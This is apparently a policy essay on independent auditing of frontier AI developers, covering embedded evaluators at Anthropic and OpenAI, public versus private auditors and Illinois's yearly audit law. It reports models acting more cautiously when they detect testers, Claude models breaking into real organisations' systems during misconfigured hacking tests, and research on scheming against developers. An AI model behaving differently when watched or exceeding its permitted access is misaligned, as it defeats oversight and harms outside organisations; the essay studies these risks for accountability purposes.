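Even a tester with ample time and access may see unusually good behaviour if the model detects who is asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in August 2026. The experiment gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person they appeared to be talking to. When that person appeared to be an employee of an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

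The effects were small on average, so they probably would not change most test scores much. The effects matter more for rare, dangerous behaviour, because even a slightly more cautious model might avoid it during the test. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the problem harder to detect.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this by Needham and colleagues, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*.

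A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not, on its own, show that the suspicion improves its behaviour or that it would misbehave otherwise. How often the model suspects a test in ordinary use also matters. A model that suspected a test in nearly every evaluation and in 90% of real conversations could hardly tell the two apart. If it suspected a test in only 5% of real conversations, it could behave well in nearly every evaluation and differently in nearly all its real work. Testers could find out whether suspicion changes behaviour by comparing versions of the same task that the model finds more and less realistic.

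Experts disagree about other remedies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that this would not let auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors also cannot sample real use until someone is using the model, whereas the institutes try to find dangers before release.

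### Public or private auditors

Governments could leave these tests to private organisations. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit systems in fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could be catastrophic, companies' claims were expensive to verify and auditors needed sensitive information. The table summarises the strengths and weaknesses that Stein, Gandhi and colleagues expect of each type of auditor.

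| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Skills | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Faces public scrutiny | Hard to adjust | Grow if the public cares about the risk | Legal mandates and security clearances |
| Private, chosen by a public body | Wants to do good work to be chosen again | Slowed by public tendering | Specialised | Depends on security clearance |
| Private, chosen by the company | May be lenient to be chosen again | Flexible | Specialised | Depends on security clearance |
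| The company's own staff | Share the company's interests | Already available | Know the product | Internal |

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require more than black-box access. Private auditors, under public oversight, could handle black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security. The researchers roughly estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

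The study describes how industries organise their audits but does not measure which arrangements catch the most problems. It assumes that an arrangement is good if it suits the industry's risks. Its general argument is still persuasive, because a government can keep secrets and compel cooperation in ways that a private firm cannot.

Stein and colleagues count a legal mandate to see models among a public body's main advantages, but AISI and the American center have no such mandate. They still have the disadvantages of public bodies, as they must work within government budgets and recruit from the same small group of specialists as AI companies, which can pay far more. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which would be difficult for a center with $10 million a year. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 suggests that a better-funded public body can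 attract people with the necessary skills.

Private testers can hire more freely than government institutes, but they are often more restricted in what they can say publicly. OpenAI's contracts require testers to get its written approval before publishing, and treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews their work for accuracy and confidentiality. It offers to pay all of them, although some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. But OpenAI decides whom to invite again, so testers have some of the same reasons to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors.

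### The risk of favouring a national industry

A public auditor does not depend on fees from the companies it audits, but its government may want those companies to succeed. Leading AI firms bring investment and military advantages, and Executive Order 14409 makes it American policy to promote AI innovation. An official who reports a serious danger could embarrass a leading domestic company and the politicians who support it.

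The American center has become less insulated from such pressure. The Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it, and the administration planned to have three of the center's senior staff report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer link to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Nobody has shown that officials changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice such a change because the center no longer publishes its safety reports.

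The US government is also a customer of the companies whose models it tests, which makes its audits second-party audits. In June, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Transformer noted that the NSA, which now decides which models need special attention, was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

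The ban on Fable 5 shows that the administration can also be severe with an American company. The wider danger is that a company's treatment may depend on its relations with the government. Published criteria would make favouritism and retaliation easier to spot.

Britain has less reason to protect the American companies whose models AISI tests, but AISI needs their goodwill. Anthropic restricted Mythos to American organisations in spring 2026 but made an exception for AISI. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being left out. AISI could lose such access if it offended a developer.

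If both institutes tested the same version of a model and published their results separately, each would serve as a check on the other. A large gap between their findings would give legislators in both countries a reason to ask whether one institute had been lenient, though it would not prove that it had.

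## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The British and American government institutes usually see a model shortly before its release. In October 2026, Anthropic let staff from an outside organisation work in its offices with access to its internal tools, and in November OpenAI signed agreements for similar but narrower arrangements. These embedded evaluators can study models still in training, read internal test results and, within limits, question employees. No law requires these arrangements, and the companies choose the evaluators, decide what they may see and can remove confidential material from their reports.

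METR, the non-profit that complained about how little time it had to test o3, has the longest record of this work. It reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its staff began working inside the company, so its findings show what an evaluator gains from closer access and what the company can still keep from the public.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic sets out in its risk reports how much danger it thinks its models pose and why. The first, in 2025, dealt with sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by planting flaws in code to help a future model. Anthropic rated this risk very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complicated tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable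 dangerous goals.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams and sample data from earlier tests. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or the evidence behind it. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm but could not publish the answers.

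METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives without stating them in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might have missed this, though METR considered it unlikely. The exchange also improved Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some.

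Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. The redactions were small and covered things like how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR thought they were justified because publishing the details would plausibly have helped competitors and done little for safety.

In March, METR (2026) examined two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the one published in February and a later revision. In May, METR (2026) rejected the reasoning in another Anthropic report, on the risks of letting AI carry out AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI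 took over all of it.

METR ran a wider pilot early that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start operating without permission. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Redactions were therefore a minor issue until the autumn.

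### Low risk because of limited capabilities

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

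This reassurance was unstable because it relied on the model not being capable enough to do serious damage, an argument that gets weaker with each more capable successor. Anthropic's first claim about Opus 4 in 2025, that it was unreliable at long tasks, had the same drawback. An argument that a model is safe because its safeguards work may also hold for its successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

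The review was fairly light, as the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an agreement that predated the embedded programme. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The review was critical and shows little sign of caution, though a veto can make reviewers cautious even if the company never uses it.

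### The redacted evidence on research speed

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems take over AI development, they could improve faster than people can check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

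Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

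Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, and it is partly about safety, because anyone who worries about AI research speeding up has reason to keep the methods from spreading. But the same reason will apply to almost any good evidence about research speed, so the public will probably see the least evidence from areas where a company is making the most rapid progress.

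The redactions also matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR could examine the redacted evidence.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the evidence with Anthropic's rules. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

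Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's report may have prompted the announcement, though Anthropic's explanation does not concede METR's point about the July models.

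### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which he asked every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to it immediately, whatever other companies did.

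OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. By then, details of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had shaken the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much easier to keep than Altman's, because a company can work with an outside evaluator without giving anyone the access an employee has.

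More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to define what the pledges should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), their open letter of 18 September, sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company, and no payment should depend on their findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
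- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. Redactions should be limited to specific interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, within a fixed period.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure even if they report some.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

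Several signatories lead organisations, including Transluce, that could do this work, so they would benefit if companies adopted the idea. But the conditions would restrict them, for instance by ruling out other contracts with the companies they assess.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, added a timetable by recommending continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months. The assessments would cover how companies monitor their internal AI agents, how they restrict what those agents can do, and whether their models pursue the intended goals.

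### The case for access during training

Most outside testers have examined the final version of a model just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers.

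Apollo argues that a test at the end of development would come too late, because a developer may use a new model internally long before customers can buy it. A model disposed to undermine its developers could do so during that period, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures. A tester who can only query a finished model cannot find out whether the company monitors every copy of it, or how staff respond when it misbehaves. Evaluators also have reason to examine training records and internal use, because the model may show behaviour there that it would avoid if it recognised a formal test.

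An episode at Anthropic supports this argument. In July 2026, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the models online. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions.

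Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search had missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling records to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found no other cases as serious.

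Anthropic rather than METR found the fourth incident, but it might not have done so without having to prepare records for an outsider. Financial audits can have a similar effect when a client tidies its accounts before the auditors arrive. In the final search, Claude reviewed transcripts from its own family of models, so an embedded evaluator could check a sample of its decisions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when it decides what to build. The agreements companies have signed so far differ greatly in how much access they give evaluators.

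### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms are an improvement on those of the October review, which let Anthropic block publication altogether.

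Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outside evaluators would see the unpublished information on the public's behalf and report their reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic said these evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models, hold no shares in the company they assess, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

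Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

Accenture is a questionable choice. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership in which the two companies would form a joint business group and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in businesses trusting Claude. The open letter's first condition would exclude it.

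### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They focus on models during training and internal use, where Apollo had argued outsiders were most needed.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR will have records from the run and saved versions of the model from different stages. It sets its own priorities within the run, so it can follow up on anything suspicious without first agreeing on a question. METR previously tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found gaps, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on another test.

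Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might sell itself to the company it audits has an unusual conflict of interest.

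The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Subject | Safety commitments, incidents, and how Anthropic trains its models | Whether models work against their developers' controls | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
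| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redaction of some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
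| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

The payment terms are one of the better features of Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept money for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks. OpenAI's influence comes instead from the access it provides. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating the next assessment. In the terms used for the Gujarat auditors, future business with OpenAI has little monetary value for Transluce, but the access it brings may be valuable.

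Transluce's agreement with OpenAI addresses this partly by making refusals public. Transluce's staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

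The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model, but the public will see results only for released ones. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the most important findings may reach only the committee. OpenAI understandably wants to keep unreleased products secret, but it could have delayed publication until release instead of forbidding it.

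### How Apollo's terms work

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assessment by six people, a long time compared with the six days that outside researchers spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Apollo largely chose the questions. On 1 October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, and the pilot tests the same four:

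1. Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
2. Demanding tests do not get the model to do so.
3. The model has never tried to do so while working inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, someone would notice.

Claims like these are a useful standard because evidence can contradict them. For example, a single confirmed attempt at subversion inside OpenAI would disprove the third claim. Proving it is much harder, since Apollo would have to trust that OpenAI's records were complete and that its monitors would have noticed an attempt. This is why the fourth claim matters to the other three.

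Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the remaining claims. Both will describe its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential.

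The most unusual rule, in the terms Mowshowitz quotes, lets Apollo publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week to save time. Apollo cannot publish this based only on the engineer's account. It can look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records are unclear, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

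The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and a careful auditor would want to confirm rumours anyway. But it is likely to obstruct findings about how the company makes decisions more than findings about its software, because software problems tend to leave more records. A disabled monitor leaves a gap in a log, while the only evidence that a manager discouraged staff from raising concerns may be the memories of those present.

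OpenAI also decides which employees may speak freely to Apollo. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees therefore could not safely use this route to report a problem confidentially.

### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Several researchers told NPR that the programme fell well short of the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations appeared to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She considered interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

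Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, choosing those most relevant to the safety claims under review. A spokesperson said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

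OpenAI could have done what Altman had promised without an agreed standard, though it is right that none exists. Letting assessors ask for more interviews is a limited concession, since the request tells the company whom they want to question. Access to Slack is more difficult because Slack would contain much that is unrelated to safety, including personal information, but a company could exclude some channels and still share others.

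Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not the pledge. He also welcomes it, because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. Both judgements seem fair. The pilots could still grow into what Altman described, and Transluce's plans for 2027 give some reason to expect that, but OpenAI hasn't committed to a date or a level of access.

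### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Gyges objects to METR serving as a check on Anthropic, arguing that it is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

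Embedding makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess will get to know them, learn to see problems from their point of view and perhaps hope to work with them later, so they can be captured without any bribery or dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and the protocols for OpenAI's programme include rules on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest. Replacing embedded staff every year or two might also help, although rotation has had mixed results in financial auditing.

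METR's record so far does not suggest that it goes easy on Anthropic. After Gyges wrote in September, METR called the company's case on misalignment far from adequate and suggested that its models might have crossed a warning threshold without the company announcing it. Those findings are evidence of METR's honesty, but they came in the early months of a closer relationship, and capture tends to develop slowly.

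Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic or OpenAI could end an evaluator's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors, because the law put them there. If a company expelled METR after a bad report, the publicity would make it look as if it had something to hide. But it could achieve much the same result more quietly by narrowing the scope of the next agreement.

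Embedded evaluators are not third parties under the strict definition in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' 2022 survey, because they have agreements with the companies they examine. They give up some independence for access that no uninvited researcher could get. This may be worthwhile, but readers then need some other way to check the evaluators' work.

Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. At present, OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different things, so they will rarely test one another's conclusions. A company could backcheck an assessment by giving two organisations the same evidence and letting each publish its own judgement. Readers could then see how much the result depended on who did the work. This would be especially useful for ambiguous evidence, such as the material on Anthropic's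 research speed, and the company would not have to make any more of that evidence public.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, which can be used to judge how much confidence these embedded evaluations deserve. The many contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who therefore helped design a standard that others may use to judge their work.

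| Level | Duration | Scope | Access | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system and the decisions about it | Inputs and outputs of several versions, their written reasoning, and some internal information | Yes |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Some model internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety documents, computing records, and interviews in several departments | Goal for the leading companies |
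| 3. High | Several years | Any area of concern | Full model internals and extensive continuous monitoring | No |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The whole company, including its hardware and governance | Enough to detect active attempts at deception | No |

Auditors at the first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate fraud. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described. They also try to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, which would address the software equivalent of the PIP fraud.

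METR's October review would not reach the first level, because the reviewers read a report and did not test a model. Transluce's pilot fits the first level in its length and most of its access, though Transluce will also see the kind of safety documents that a second-level auditor would. Apollo has enough time for a second-level assessment and unusually good access to training records, but it will examine only one kind of risk. OpenAI also controls Apollo's interviews, whereas a second-level auditor would question staff from safety, security, policy and product teams.

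METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to the second level and might exceed it in some respects if its access resembles an employee's. The third level requires the authority to investigate any area of concern over several years, which METR has only if Anthropic continues to grant it. Still, in January Brundage and colleagues described the first level as the peak of existing practice, so outside evaluation of the leading companies advanced considerably within the year.

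The scale also helps show how accurate work can mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor's finding is right for the part of the company examined but readers apply it to the whole. A developer may have a well-controlled public product and an internal model with more freedom and weaker safeguards. Safe components can also become unsafe when engineers combine them, for example by giving a model new tools. Transluce's public report will carry this risk because it can describe only released models. Readers would learn little from a favourable result about the unreleased models that OpenAI's staff are already using.

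## Illinois's yearly audit of frontier developers

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can end their embedded evaluations whenever they choose. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). He signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the state's House unanimously, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

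The auditor will check whether a company keeps the safety promises it has published, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether those promises are good enough.

### Who needs an audit, and from when

A company needs an audit if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. The revenue threshold leaves out companies that train very capable models but sell little. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by Ilya Sutskever, may be one of them, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

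The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. For example, a company that already has a large enough model and first earns more than $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and would have to hire auditors from 1 April.

The Act's duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have almost no compliance record to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until 2029.

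### The auditor's independence and access

Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the Act does not define "financial interest", limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer, or expressly bar the auditor from selling that developer other services. It is unclear, for example, whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture.

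Auditors will have the same motive to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had before the reform. The motive may even be stronger, because very few companies train models on this scale, while Gujarat's audit firms could choose among hundreds of plants. An auditor with three equally valuable clients would lose a third of its income if one left.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets but would make it harder to recheck the audit later. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or testing models, though the EU lets platform auditors do both.

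### What the report must contain and who may read it

The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. That section also requires developers to publish a report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used internally, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in another section, although a framework must describe how the developer handles incidents.

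If the auditor finds important departures from the rules, the report must explain them and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and to send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may first redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself.

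The state's copy contains the same redactions, and officials who request the report are entitled only to a redacted version. The European Commission receives platform audits in full. The Illinois Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during investigations.

These redactions could remove a great deal, because a developer could probably claim as a trade secret the kind of evidence that was missing from METR's report on Anthropic's research speed. The Act also doesn't give auditors the right, which METR had, to say whether their findings depend on the missing material.

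### Fines

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking these rules. The version the Illinois General Assembly passed caps the fine at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the rules if it skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework. An audit report that describes a failure to follow the framework would therefore give the attorney general evidence for a case.

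Even the higher fine is at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company the Act covers, while the EU can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover. The maximum fine for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues think a single audit based mainly on direct evidence would cost. A developer is therefore likely to worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The Act does not provide for backchecks or set a penalty for an auditor who issues a false pass. In terms of the inequality used for Gujarat's auditors, a lenient auditor in Illinois has valuable business to protect (V), a low chance of being caught (p) and little to lose if caught beyond its reputation (F).

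### Measuring a developer against its own promises

A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it responds if so. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons such as biological ones, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes control. Within those limits, the developer sets its own thresholds.

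Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 85% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promised tests | The multiple-choice test | The multiple-choice test and a practical exercise with outside experts |
| Promised response | Extra safeguards if the model scores above 90% | Extra safeguards if the model scores above 60% |
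| What the developer did | Ran the test and released the model without extra safeguards | Ran the test and added the safeguards, but skipped the exercise |
| Likely audit finding | Complied | Departed from its framework |

Developer A would get a clean report even though its model has weaker protection. The public would learn that A ran the test it promised, recorded the score accurately and applied its own rule. This is useful because a company could otherwise publish a framework and ignore it. But readers would still have to judge for themselves whether 90% is a sensible threshold, whether a multiple-choice test can reveal the danger, and whether A should have released the model.

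The Act also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that some frameworks are already too vague to audit, with statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If A expected its next model to score 93%, it could raise its threshold to 95% first, though outsiders would be able to see the change.

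The ban on misleading statements gives auditors one way to look beyond the framework. If A publicly called the risk low while its own researchers had evidence that it was high, the auditor could report a violation even if A had followed its framework. However, the ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Supporters of the Act accept that its standard is limited. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that helped shape the bill, told WTTW that a developer could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. He wants outsiders to eventually judge whether models are ready for release. The NYU center defends the narrower audit for now because experts still disagree about how to measure safety, but it urges other states to set minimum standards for frameworks.

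That disagreement is a good reason not to make auditors certify models as safe, but a weaker reason to leave the quality of the framework out of the audit altogether. METR has repeatedly criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports even though there is no agreed safety standard, and Illinois could have asked auditors for a similar opinion without attaching a fine to it.

### What a yearly audit can catch

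A yearly audit is too slow to warn the public about a particular model. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every January, May and September. An auditor examines the developer's 2028 conduct and delivers the report at the end of March 2029. The developer publishes it at the end of April, after it has replaced every main model it used in 2028.

| Model released | Model replaced | Time from replacement to published audit |
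|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2028 | 12 months |
| 1 May 2028 | 1 September 2028 | 8 months |
| 1 September 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 4 months |
| 1 January 2029 | 1 May 2029 | 12 months, in the next year's report |

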